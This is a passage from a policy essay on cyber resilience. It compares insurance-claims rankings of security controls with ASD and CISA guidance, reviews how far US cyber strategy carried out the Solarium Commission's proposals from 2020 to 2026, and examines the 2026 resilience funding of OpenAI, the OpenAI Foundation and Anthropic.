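A useless measure would therefore rank far above everything else in the table. Hardening almost certainly helps, since attackers often exploit weak default settings, but some of its lead may come from other differences between firms that do it and firms that don't. Marsh McLennan could test this by comparing firms that gave similar answers to the other questions.

Other results also suggest that the ratios reflect more than the effect of each security measure. Patching the most dangerous flaws within seven days has a signal strength of only 1.57, compared with 2.19 for the next most dangerous. Firms that patch less urgent flaws this fast are probably the most diligent. Multi-factor authentication for sensitive data scores 0.84, which taken literally means that firms with it were 19% more likely to have an event. This is probably because firms with valuable data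 attract more attacks and are also more likely to protect it.

Claims are also an incomplete record of attacks. An organisation that never notices a break-in doesn't report it, as the Medicare case shows, so good monitoring can raise the number of reported events and make monitoring look less useful than it is. Uninsured organisations, which probably include many of the smallest, are missing. Firms report their own security practices, and for patching they give their target time rather than the time it actually takes.

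The study also counts small and ruinous incidents equally. Marsh McLennan deliberately left out measures that mainly reduce the damage, such as backups, which ASD ranks first against ransomware. A single year of data is also weak evidence about rare disasters that hit many firms at once, because most years contain none, which also makes them hard to insure.

Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in the results. It arranges insurance, sells advice on cyber risk and planned to use the findings in its own model of clients' losses, so it benefits if firms believe they can use its data to decide what to buy. In its press release, Marsh McLennan (2023) described firms with hardening as "nearly six times less likely" to have a cyber incident, and presented the ratios as evidence of how well each measure works. But this interest gives it no obvious reason to favour hardening over multi-factor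 authentication, and the finding did not favour the three measures that insurers had recommended most.

### Logins or monitoring first

A basic security operations centre has a higher signal strength (2.19) than complete multi-factor authentication (1.44), but ASD ranks them the other way round. This is partly because ASD and Marsh McLennan define monitoring differently. ASD's continuous detection requires immediate automated analysis of records from across the organisation, at very high cost. Marsh McLennan also counts alerts and basic monitoring from an outside company, which a small hospital could afford more easily.

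Complete multi-factor authentication is probably a better first purchase than continuous monitoring for a hospital that has neither. It costs less to maintain, and it can block a login with a stolen password when no staff are on duty. The claims data are too weak to overturn ASD's judgement, but they suggest that a hospital should extend the check to every important login, because none of the three partial uses showed much association with claims.

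The two rankings agree more closely on other measures. ASD grades restricting administrator rights and prompt updates as "essential", and Marsh McLennan's study ranks managing administrator rights second and fast patching joint fourth. The rankings differ again over hardening. ASD rates the nearest measure in its table, standard secure settings for operating systems, only "very good".

The claims do not raise authentication's score for breadth above 1. They come from factories, schools, shops and other businesses, which is promising, but the study has no separate result for multi-factor authentication in each industry. The overall figure of 1.44 could also reflect better management at the firms that use multi-factor authentication everywhere.

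A follow-up, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), found smaller differences. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) says that it compared the answers of thousands of organisations with claims. Firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a break-in were 13% less likely to have a serious event. Each increase of 25 percentage points in the share of computers with software that detects and responds to attacks went with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If each step removes a tenth of the remaining risk, going from no computers to all of them would cut it by about a third:

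1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Firms with phishing-resistant logins were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other multi-factor authentication. The gain is modest, probably because attackers have other ways in, such as unpatched software or account recovery. Firms may also use phishing-resistant logins for only some accounts.

Hardening came first again in 2025, followed by detection software, monitoring, staff training and response planning. The order of such closely spaced measures shouldn't carry much weight. *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025), published the day after the release, listed response planning fourth, while Marsh McLennan's page now lists it fifth.

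### The American performance goals

The United States has a third list, which is better than the other two at showing how long a measure takes. CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals Version 2.0* (2025) sets voluntary minimum practices for infrastructure operators, especially small and medium-sized ones, and rates each for cost, impact and ease of implementation. Ease replaced an earlier rating for complexity. CISA also defined the ratings for the first time:

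| Rating | Low or simple | Moderate | High or complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under 5% of the yearly security budget | 5–15% | Over 15% |
| Impact | Prevents limited harm | Prevents serious harm | Prevents severe or catastrophic harm |
| Ease of implementation | A few months | 4 to 8 months | About a year or longer |

At least 22 of the goals are rated high-impact, so the cost and ease ratings are more useful for ranking them. Changing default passwords, giving administrators separate accounts and limiting each account to the access it needs are all cheap and simple, with high impact. Multi-factor authentication is rated moderate for both cost and ease. Fixing known flaws, dividing a network into sections and hiring outsiders to test the defences are expensive and complex. Backups are also expensive. By CISA's definitions, these four expensive goals together would take more than 60%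 of a year's security budget.

If the adaptation buffer lasts four months, then going by the ease ratings, an operator that starts work on multi-factor authentication at the first warning would finish between the end of the buffer and four months later. A patching programme that takes a year would be at least eight months late. An operator without a patching programme should therefore start one now, and change its default passwords in the meantime.

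The ratings are still expert judgements, and one of them looks doubtful after the Medicare break-in. CISA gives a low impact rating to keeping a public address where outsiders can report security flaws. Services Australia learned of its intruder through such an address.

ExecutiveGov reports that CISA found better security among 7,791 infrastructure organisations after it introduced the goals in 2022. But all of them had signed up for CISA's free scans for security weaknesses, so the scans could explain the improvement, and organisations that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest.

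### Attackers who use AI

None of the three lists measures how well anything works against AI-enabled attackers. Marsh McLennan's 2023 study covers a period that ended a year before ChatGPT appeared, and ASD's table is older. The four goals CISA added in its 2025 revision cover managing the security programme, overseeing outside IT providers, limiting access and communicating during incidents. None of the four is specifically about AI.

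In April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had found flaws that had survived decades of human review, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) kept the Essential Eight as the baseline but told organisations to cut unnecessary internet connections and adopt a "patch every day" mentality. Its old table sets a 48-hour deadline only for fixing flaws of extreme risk. It now advises organisations to consider installing every fix, whatever the flaw's severity, because attackers can combine several minor flaws and official severity ratings may come too late.

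A patching target protects a firm less when attackers move faster. Suppose criminals need 14 days to turn a published fix into an attack. A firm that patches within seven days is never exposed, and one that takes 30 days is exposed for 16. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the first firm is exposed for six days and the second for 29. The faster firm is still safer but no longer fully protected, so the signal strength of 2.19 from 2021 may be too high now. *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (iTnews, 2026) reports an Australian government warning that AI is shortening attacks from days to hours.

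Daily patching also takes more work as AI finds more flaws. Microsoft's June 2026 monthly update contained a company record of 206 fixes. A later update from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that its advice is "largely unchanged". It adds that organisations don't need the most advanced models, because well-designed software around ordinary models can produce comparable results. But defenders keep an advantage only if they adopt such tools at least as quickly as attackers and have people to act on the findings. Staffing therefore limits how much a hospital can gain from patching, even though lists of security measures show patching as a separate item.

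Measures that remove a way in should hold up better than those that rely on reacting quickly. However fast attackers work, they can't reach a service that is no longer connected to the internet. The value of teaching users to avoid phishing emails is more doubtful, because AI can write many convincing ones. The advantage of phishing-resistant logins over other kinds should grow as fake calls and websites improve, and Marsh McLennan could check whether the 9% difference grows in later claims.

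ASD Essentials, the successor to ASD's Essential Eight, reflects some of these changes. It sets goals and gives organisations more freedom in how to meet them, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026). It suggests starting with login systems and the devices that connect a network to the internet, before business systems and staff laptops, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*. Stephanie Crowe, who heads ASD's cyber security centre, said that AI is helping attackers find and exploit weaknesses in those connecting devices faster. The change will take a year or two, and government agencies will be assessed under both frameworks next year.

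An organisation's own AI agents are a further gap. The nearest American goal, on limiting access, covers automated processes as well as people. Chris Horlyck of ASD told iTnews that the new framework might gain a chapter on agents, because they need their own identities and access rules and ordinary security measures were not designed for prompt injection.

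## All four on one list: US cyber strategy from 2020 to 2026

A government, unlike a single organisation, can use all four mechanisms. In 2020 a US commission made proposals for each in one report. Congress and three administrations have since had six years to act on it.

### What the Solarium Commission proposed

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission through the 2019 defence act to work out how the country should defend itself against serious cyberattacks. Senator Angus King, an independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, led it. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) published 82 recommendations under six pillars.

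The first pillar was government reform, which the commission called the "common foundation" for everything else because it thought the government was too slow and had too few skilled people to protect networks or respond to attacks. Two of the pillar's five main recommendations were to strengthen CISA and to recruit and keep more cyber specialists. One in three public-sector cyber jobs, more than 33,000, was vacant at the time. CyberCorps, which gives students scholarships in return for government service, had produced 3,600 graduates since 2001, or about 190 a year. The commission wanted it to grow to as many as 2,000 students a year.

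The commission's fourth pillar, on making the market produce better security, covered liability and insurance. The commission wanted Congress to make the company that supplies a finished product liable when attackers exploit a flaw it knew about and did not fix within a reasonable time. It thought a healthy insurance market could improve firms' behaviour as much as regulation could, but that insurers lacked the trained staff and common standards to price cyber risk. States regulate American insurance, so the federal government had little direct power over it. The commission therefore proposed a federally funded research centre to develop training for insurers' staff and certificates for cyber policies. It also supported a study of a government backstop.

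Authentication received the least attention. The commission asked Congress to order a plan for getting email providers to adopt DMARC, a standard that blocks messages with a forged sender address. None of the 82 recommendations has logins in its title. In a side box, the commission urged everyone to use multi-factor authentication and cited Google research in which even the most basic version stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks and more than three-quarters of targeted ones. It cited no comparable result for liability or insurance. The commission may have left logins out of its recommendations because it regarded them as each organisation's own decision.

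### How much the government carried out

The commission's successor, CSC 2.0, grades progress every year. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025) gives the following results for the original 82 recommendations.

| Year | Implemented | Nearly implemented | On track | Little progress or serious barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 13% | 44% | 21% |
| 2022 | 30% | 28% | 27% | 15% |
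| 2023 | 40% | 28% | 22% | 10% |
| 2024 | 48% | 32% | 12% | 9% |
| 2025 | 35% | 34% | 17% | 13% |

The number of implemented recommendations fell from 39 in 2024 to 29 in 2025. CyberScoop reported that the 2025 assessment was the first of the five to show the country going backwards.

A recommendation is graded "implemented" once Congress has passed a law, the president has issued an order or the government has taken some other definitive step, so the grades don't measure whether attacks were prevented. The graders have an interest in the proposals, since Montgomery was the commission's executive director. They write that the government has implemented or nearly implemented more than three-quarters of the commission's 116 recommendations, a total that includes those from later papers. But their own counts for those two grades are 42 and 37, which together make 68%.

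The reversals they describe came mostly from officials cutting staff and funding, and seldom from Congress repealing a law. For example, Congress had written a cyber bureau at the State Department into law, but the grade dropped from full to partial implementation after staff and budget cuts.

Staffing shows the same pattern. Congress created the post of national cyber director and gave CISA the power to demand information from companies. CISA used that power to contact more than 3,000 organisations about industrial equipment exposed on the internet. Congress also wrote the CyberSentry monitoring programme into law. CISA then lost about a third of its staff, and lapsed contracts reportedly kept national laboratories from analysing CyberSentry's data. Restoring CISA's staff and budget is now one of Ma and Montgomery's five priorities.

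The insurance proposals stalled. The US still has no national standard for how insurers assess cyber risk or handle claims. The association of state insurance regulators told Congress in March 2025 that it supported better models of cyber risk but opposed any federal override of state rules. The government has so far funded university research on the backstop.

On authentication, Ma and Montgomery report progress in securing internet routing and the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, but they mention no plan for email providers. The government did more to secure its own logins when President Biden's May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity required federal agencies to adopt multi-factor authentication.

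### The 2023 and 2026 strategies

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023, mainly argued that users, small businesses and local governments carried too much of the burden of security, and that the companies best able to reduce risk should carry more. The strategy set a separate objective for each of the four mechanisms, and the one on liability applied this argument most clearly.

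The Trump administration replaced it on 6 March 2026 with a seven-page strategy, much shorter than its predecessors, according to Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026) lists its six pillars: adversary behaviour, "common sense regulation", federal networks, critical infrastructure, emerging technologies, and cyber talent.

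| Mechanism | 2020 commission | 2023 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | First pillar | Objective 4.6: a national workforce strategy | Sixth pillar: talent and capacity |
| Liability | Fourth pillar: companies pay for known flaws they leave unfixed | Objective 3.3: a software liability law | No pillar |
| Insurance | Fourth pillar: certificates and a backstop study | Objective 3.6: explore a backstop | No pillar |
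| Authentication | Fourth pillar: email | Objective 4.5: a digital identity system | No pillar |

Of the four, only staffing has its own pillar in the 2026 strategy. The pillars are broad, though, and any serious effort to secure federal networks would include authentication. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each pillar mirrors earlier government policy.

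The larger change is in what the government wants from companies. The Biden administration wanted software makers to pay for insecure products, while the Trump administration promises to streamline cyber rules and "unleash" companies against hackers by rewarding them for finding and disrupting hostile networks (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026)). A summary on Mondaq lists removing ineffective regulation among the strategy's main themes. According to EDUCAUSE, the strategy places no new regulatory obligations on colleges and universities.

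The strategy also relies more on punishing attackers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) notes that responses will not be limited to the "cyber realm". The commission also wanted to punish attackers, but it gave priority to making attacks fail. Punishing attackers requires identifying them. The government has become quicker at attributing attacks to foreign states over the past five years, but in August 2025 it closed an intelligence centre that the commission had wanted to expand, partly to improve attribution.

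### Why software liability did not become law

The commission began its case for liability with the user, who can usually do nothing about a known flaw except stop using the program until the maker issues a fix. Makers compete to be first on the market, and the cost of an insecure product falls mostly on their customers. The commission cited research in which half of all flaws still had no fix 438 days after disclosure and a quarter had none after three years. Makers fixed serious flaws no faster than minor ones. If a court had treated 90 days as a reasonable time to issue a fix, makers would have missed the deadline for more than half of the flaws.

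Under the proposal, one company would be responsible for each product, normally the one whose licence agreement the user accepts. Its duty would last as long as it supported the product, or a year after the last update that added features, whichever was longer. It would also have to tell buyers about known flaws it had not fixed. In Lawfare's *Legal Considerations Raised by the U.S. Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*, the commission's legal advisers describe this as tort liability, meaning victims could sue for compensation.

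The Biden administration went further in 2023. It wanted to stop powerful software companies from using contracts to escape all liability, and to protect companies from lawsuits if they followed secure development practices. Volunteers who write open-source components would not be responsible for the commercial products that contain them.

*That Didn't Take Long*, a 2020 post from the law firm Wiley, objected that the commission "may vastly oversimplify" how companies create and distribute fixes. A fix for a phone may need work from the chip maker and the operating system developer before the phone company can send it out. The post also pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission already takes action against makers of connected devices for unreasonable security.

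The first objection is a good reason to set deadlines carefully but a weaker reason to reject liability altogether, because the phone company can write deadlines into its contracts with suppliers and its customers can't. A rushed fix can also do damage, such as by stopping a hospital's machines, so a court would have to allow time for testing.

King told CyberScoop in 2020 that the commission did not want to hold companies responsible for flaws they did not know about. This limit makes the proposal fairer, but it could discourage companies from searching their own products for flaws. The commission partly addressed this by counting a flaw as known if an outsider had reported it or a public database listed it. AI makes this rule more demanding because outsiders can now find and report many more flaws in the same product, so a company's legal duties might grow each month even if the product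 hasn't changed.

The law would also prevent only some of the harm. The commission cited a 2015 Verizon report, which found that 99.9% of the flaws attackers were using had been public for more than a year and that most already had a fix. Where a fix existed, the maker had done its part, but the user had not installed it. The commission suggested studying a cap on insurance payments for incidents that involve unpatched systems, which would put pressure on users as well. Attackers who use AI now exploit new flaws much faster, so makers' delays may matter more than they did in 2015.

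Congress passed no liability law, even while the White House supported one. In January 2025, almost two years after the 2023 strategy, the outgoing national cyber director said his office had developed "policy considerations" on liability for the next administration and Congress. The same month, President Biden ordered federal software suppliers to submit evidence that they developed their products securely. President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025 but kept an instruction for NIST to update its guidance on secure software.

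The change of president therefore explains why the executive branch stopped pursuing liability, but not why it had made so little progress by then. Part of the reason is probably how Congress works. Ma and Montgomery describe several committees with overlapping and sometimes competing authority over cybersecurity, and no interest in combining them. Industry opposition probably mattered too, although a law firm's blog post describes only the objections, not how much influence they had.

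The government has also relaxed some purchasing rules that it could have used to similar effect. In April 2025 Trump ordered a rewrite of federal purchasing rules that favours low-cost commercial products and removes provisions that no statute requires, including some on cybersecurity. Alston & Bird's *The Digital Download* (2026) reports that the Defense Department has suspended the second phase of its security certification for contractors, which would have brought more formal assessments from November 2026. Contractors must still meet the underlying security requirements. The Gold Eagle programme addresses the same problem as liability, but by helping software makers instead of holding them liable.

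### Different orders for priority, law and money

Washington's order of priority among the four mechanisms depends on whether one looks at strategies, laws or budgets.

| Mechanism | Place in strategies | Federal action | Federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | First in 2020, last of six pillars in 2026 | Several laws | Most of the spending, but with large cuts |
| Liability | Central in 2023, no pillar in 2026 | No law | Almost none needed |
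| Insurance | Secondary in 2020 and 2023, no pillar in 2026 | No national standard or backstop | Research grants |
| Authentication | Minor in 2020, an objective in 2023, no pillar in 2026 | Orders to federal agencies | Spread across agencies' own budgets |

The 2023 strategy gave liability the most weight in its argument, but the government enacted less on liability than on authentication, insurance or staffing. Staffing received the most money, but it was also cut the most by the administration. The administration announced its pillar on cyber talent in March 2026, before CISA had begun to replace the people it had lost. According to Cyber Daily's *Trump releases US National Cyber Strategy* (2026), the White House said the pillars would guide spending through later policy documents. CISA's large hiring drive followed later that year.

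Companies and their customers would bear nearly all the cost of liability, so a comparison of government budgets will always put staffing far ahead, however much the government values liability. Changes in spending are more informative, and the White House and Congress disagreed on them. For fiscal 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved a 5% cut to CISA's budget, far less than the White House had requested. Congressional spending committees also rejected a proposed $325 million cut at NIST and increased its funding instead.

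Outside experts still include staffing in their recommendations. *The Cyber Gap* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report on Chinese hacking by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, makes rebuilding federal capacity one of its four main recommendations. The others are to share more information about Chinese campaigns, increase the consequences China faces for hacking and strengthen networks.

### Whether ease of enactment explains the result

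Much of the record fits the explanation that the government adopted whatever met the least resistance. At least a dozen of the commission's recommendations became law through the defence act that Congress passes every year. Most of these create an office, direct an agency or set up a voluntary programme. Proposals that place duties on companies did worse, especially those that would require companies to pay.

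In 2022, Congress required infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, but CISA had not issued the final rules when Ma and Montgomery published their report in October 2025. Some lawmakers thought the draft rules were too burdensome. The Securities and Exchange Commission made listed companies disclose major incidents, but nobody made software companies pay for harm caused by their products.

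Ease does not explain every outcome, because even cheap proposals can fail when no agency or industry cares enough to push for them. The email proposal called only for a plan and a report within a year, which would have cost little and imposed no duty on anyone at first, but it seems to have led to no action on email. Congress never created the Bureau of Cyber Statistics, a small agency that would have collected data on attacks and on which defences work.

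We also can't conclude from the record that the government ignored effectiveness. The commission's evidence was strongest for multi-factor authentication, which was also easy to adopt because a president could order federal agencies to use it. The government had little direct evidence on liability or insurance, though the statistics bureau might have supplied some.

Measures that are easy to enact can also be easy to undo. An administration can shrink an agency within months by letting people go, but repealing a liability law would need another act of Congress. The EU's product liability law of 1985 has lasted for more than 40 years. This matters to anyone deciding where to spend political effort. Suppose that a campaign for more staff has a 60% chance of success and the gain lasts four years, while a campaign for a liability law has a 10% chance and the law lasts 30 years:

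- staffing: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 expected years of protection
- liability: 0.1 × 30 = 3 expected years of protection

If a year of liability law did as much good as a year of staffing and the campaigns cost the same, liability would be a slightly better investment, even though the law is unlikely to pass. The numbers are invented, and staffing would rank higher if the law had a 5% chance of passing. A country that expects AI-enabled attacks to grow quickly should also give more weight to protection in the next few years, which favours staffing.

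## Where funders and AI companies put resilience money in 2026

Charities and companies can pay for resilience without waiting for legislators to act. The largest commitments of 2026 came from OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

### What the OpenAI Foundation funds

The OpenAI Foundation became a large funder only in 2026. It gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the next year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that by early December it had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million.

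Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, announced in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, with more to come. They cover four areas:

- biological resilience, meaning measures that work against any germ, such as protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and early detection of outbreaks
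- cyber resilience, especially for organisations that can't afford good defences
- the safety of AI models, including independent bodies to evaluate them
- the effects of AI on young people, starting with independent research

Zaremba says the foundation chose these areas because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". He also argues that large companies can pay for their own cyber security, while poorer organisations will struggle to adopt AI defences in time. This is a version of the neglectedness criterion and a good reason to help the small utilities and councils that depend on CISA's advisers.

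Funders who want results soon have little reason to support slow measures such as liability reform, even though these need an early start. The EU's new product liability rules took more than four years to go from proposal to law in force.

Zaremba uses "resilience" to mean more than adaptation, including research that makes a model more truthful or obedient. That research may be an excellent use of money, but it doesn't help a hospital against a criminal using an open-weight model.

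The foundation has published amounts for several of its programmes.

| Programme | Amount | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | May |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million | June |
| Public data for health research | More than $125 million | September |
| Alzheimer's and other diseases | $100 million | April |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million | October |

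The jobs figure comes from a Russian report in The Insider, *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, which draws on Reuters. The health data figure comes from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026). OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the 163 organisations that received community grants.

These programmes add up to about $655 million, and resilience makes up a fifth of that. If they all count towards the $1 billion, the purpose of the remaining $345 million is unclear. Depending on how much of that remainder it gets, resilience would receive between 13% and nearly half of the $1 billion.

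By the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation had not itemised its resilience grants, and its home page still linked the programme to Zaremba's June essay. Its posts since August covered health data, smallholder farmers, voice technology, civil society, recruitment and a new board member. An August recruitment post mentions support for detecting biological threats but gives no recipients or amounts.

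Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the money goes to defenders. An equal split among the four areas would give cyber resilience about $33 million, which would not replace the $45 million of training support that CISA alone planned to end.

### What OpenAI gives directly

OpenAI, the company, has made separate commitments, mostly in the form of its own products. On 3 September, the day it began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, it announced a $1 billion programme called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. The programme offers AI security tools, training and technical help to organisations that run essential services, starting in the United States (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes the $1 billion as product credits and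 subsidised access.

A dollar of credit costs the supplier less than a dollar to provide. If, for example, OpenAI spent 40 cents on computing for every dollar it normally charges, the $1 billion in credits would cost it $400 million if defenders used them all and $200 million if they used half. The company also gains customers who may later pay full price.

Credits are still useful to an organisation that has skilled staff, as Hugging Face's investigation showed. If OpenAI divided the $1 billion equally among 7,791 organisations, the number of infrastructure operators in CISA's study of its free scans, each would get about $128,000 worth of help. That much cash might pay a security engineer for a year, but a water company with no engineer can't use credits to hire one.

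Credits also commit defenders to one supplier. A utility that wanted an open-weight model in reserve, as Hugging Face advises, would need money for computers and for someone to run them.

OpenAI's older programme for cyber security research, which began as a $1 million initiative to improve and measure AI's usefulness to defenders, has moved in the same direction. In February 2026 OpenAI changed the programme's focus to "large-scale deployment of our models" and added $10 million in credits, according to the text in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. OpenAI also offers vetted developers and American government partners access to its biology model, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

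The company's cash grants are much smaller. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced 14 projects chosen from more than 400 applications. They share $1 million in cash, about $71,000 each on average, and up to $1 million in credits. Nine are about the economy and five about resilience. In one of the resilience projects, the Institute for Security and Technology will work out how AI companies and governments should respond to uncontrolled self-improvement by an AI system. In another, the Nuclear Threat Initiative will design a way for countries to share information about AI and biological threats. The other three will study AI safety training for national security staff, computer simulations of government policy, and the quality of parliamentary oversight in South Korea.

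The remaining cash went to research. OpenAI gave $7.5 million in February to the Alignment Project, a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In November it committed $2 million for research on AI and children (EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026)). Together with the policy grants, these come to $10.5 million, or about 1% of a total that also includes about $1.01 billion in credits, access and support.

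### Research funding through the British government

The Alignment Project has more than £27 million ($34 million) from all its funders, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. It typically gives each project £50,000 to £1 million, and may add computing resources and advice. The projects are in fields that include economics, game theory and cryptography. The fund supports research on making AI systems do what people intend, so it too falls outside adaptation.

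The fund's structure is more relevant here than its subject. AISI runs the selection, and OpenAI says its contribution, about a fifth of the money, doesn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one. OpenAI also gives an unusual reason for paying outsiders. It says progress may depend on breakthroughs that make today's main methods obsolete, so someone should fund research that would matter even if those methods fail. A company is unlikely to do enough of this research itself, because it has built its products on the current methods.

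### What Anthropic wants governments to fund

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework of policy proposals, mainly for the US government. The first part covers duties on developers. The second covers investments in resilience to biological and cyber attacks, two areas Anthropic chose because the measures there are "clearest and most tractable". The framework comes with no grants, and the resilience part gives no prices.

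Anthropic's view of timing differs from Zaremba's. It wants governments to start now on measures such as stockpiles, stronger infrastructure and response teams, because they take years to build and nobody can create them during a crisis. It also says many of them are worth having however AI develops.

One short proposal on authentication would speed up the adoption of phishing-resistant logins and of standards that show where content came from. Other proposals also include identity checks. Anthropic wants companies that make synthetic DNA to verify customers who order dangerous sequences, laboratories to vet people who work with the most dangerous pathogens, and AI developers to check who gets their strongest hacking tools.

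The proposals on staffing are much more detailed. Governments would pay for engineers to work inside organisations that can't defend themselves, such as water utilities, school districts, regional hospitals and rural electricity cooperatives. These organisations would also share regional security centres. The engineers would start by listing the equipment each organisation owns, installing updates promptly, and taking industrial machinery off the internet, in some cases with a device that lets data out but nothing in. This resembles the Australian and American advice on basic measures, except that government-funded engineers would do the work.

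Anthropic also wants the national cyber security agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of reported software flaws, each in under seven days. CISA's current hiring drive would raise its staff by about 27% from the level of March 2026. If its capacity to handle reports grew by the same proportion, each person would have to process about eight times as many reports to reach the lower target and 79 times as many to reach the upper one:

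10 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 8 and 100 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 79

Better tools might give an eightfold gain if they could do nearly all the work on each report. A 79-fold gain would mean people checked almost nothing, which seems unwise for repairs to a hospital or power station.

To deter biological attacks, Anthropic proposes laboratories, reference databases and rapid-response teams that can trace where a pathogen came from, so that attackers can be held to account. This tracing would also help a victim or government that wanted to sue, but Anthropic does not propose any new right to compensation.

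Anthropic discusses liability when it considers how a federal AI law should affect state law. It says that complying with the federal rules should not give a company immunity, or a presumption in its favour, under state law. It also wants Congress to leave people's existing claims in state courts intact. Developers would face civil penalties for breaking the new rules, but that money would go to the government rather than to victims. In the section on resilience, Anthropic proposes legal protection for developers who share information about threats with each other and with the government, but it does not propose insurance.

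### How the money divides among the four mechanisms

The table leaves out the grants for health, jobs and community groups. The last column roughly sorts the 28 measures in the resilience part of Anthropic's framework by main purpose.

| Mechanism | Commitments with published amounts | Anthropic's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | None identified | 1 |
| Liability | None identified | 0 |
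| Insurance | One small grant, for insurance against job loss | 0 |
| Defensive staffing | About $1.01 billion, nearly all in OpenAI's products and support | 7 |
| Other | About $36 million, plus five small policy grants | 20 |
| No published breakdown | More than $130 million from the OpenAI Foundation | – |

Staffing gets by far the most money, but most of that money makes existing defenders more productive rather than adding many new ones. Anthropic's seven proposals would pay for people if governments adopted them.

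The insurance grant went to the Progressive Policy Institute, an American research organisation. The institute will design a prototype of "livelihood insurance", which would pay workers when their occupation changes broadly. Workers would not have to show that AI caused their own job loss, so the insurance avoids one of the problems that AI exclusions create. But it protects people from economic change and would not help victims of cyberattacks.

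### Why liability and insurance attract so little

A grant can pay an engineer's salary this month, but only a legislature or a court can create a legal duty to pay for harm. The Biden administration supported software liability for almost two years and Congress passed no law establishing it, so a charity might well conclude that its money would achieve more elsewhere. American law also limits how much charities may spend on lobbying.

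Insurance needs customers who will pay premiums and investors who will accept losses. A charity could supply some capital, but a $1 billion gift would be used up covering only a tenth of a $10 billion correlated loss.

Funders could still help in limited ways. A charity could pay researchers to compare insurance claims from similar firms, which would fix the main weakness of Marsh McLennan's rankings. It could also pay lawyers to draft a model liability law or to bring an early case under the EU's new directive. One per cent of the foundation's $130 million is $1.3 million, more than the cash OpenAI divided among all 14 policy projects. The work is neglected enough that a small sum might achieve a lot, though the work could easily lead to nothing if no legislature takes it up.

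The apparent lack of funding for authentication is harder to explain, because a charity can buy security keys. At €250,000 for a hospital with 5,000 staff, $130 million would equip more than 400 such hospitals. Funders may think each organisation should cover its own logins as an ordinary expense, as the Solarium Commission apparently did. They may also know that old software is a bigger obstacle than the price of the keys. Some of the foundation's unpublished cyber grants may pay for authentication.

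### Conflicts of interest

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely its stake in OpenAI. If the company's value fell by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than it has promised to give away in a year. A law that made AI developers pay for the harm their models cause could easily lower the company's value by that much. The foundation therefore has a financial reason to prefer tools and research to liability, whether or not anyone there thinks in those terms.

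The same stake gives it a reason to care about safety, since a disaster traced to OpenAI would destroy much of its own wealth. That incentive is weaker for harm that nobody can trace or that someone causes with another company's open-weight model.

The OpenAI Foundation replies that it is a separate nonprofit corporation that "operates independently" of the company. It is legally separate, but the two remain close. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, Zaremba helped to found OpenAI, and the foundation's board controls the company. The foundation's *Open roles* lists a job managing the partnership with OpenAI over access to models and computing, although the job also involves dealing with other suppliers. Some grants have better safeguards. For example, community groups that receive unrestricted money may use any company's AI tools, or none.

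OpenAI says that choices about AI "should not be made by technology companies alone", and that it wants independent organisations to challenge its assumptions. Its grant for research on children lets the scientists control their conclusions and publish negative findings. These commitments protect a project's results once it has funding, but they don't affect which questions get funded, where a preference for the company's own products would show.

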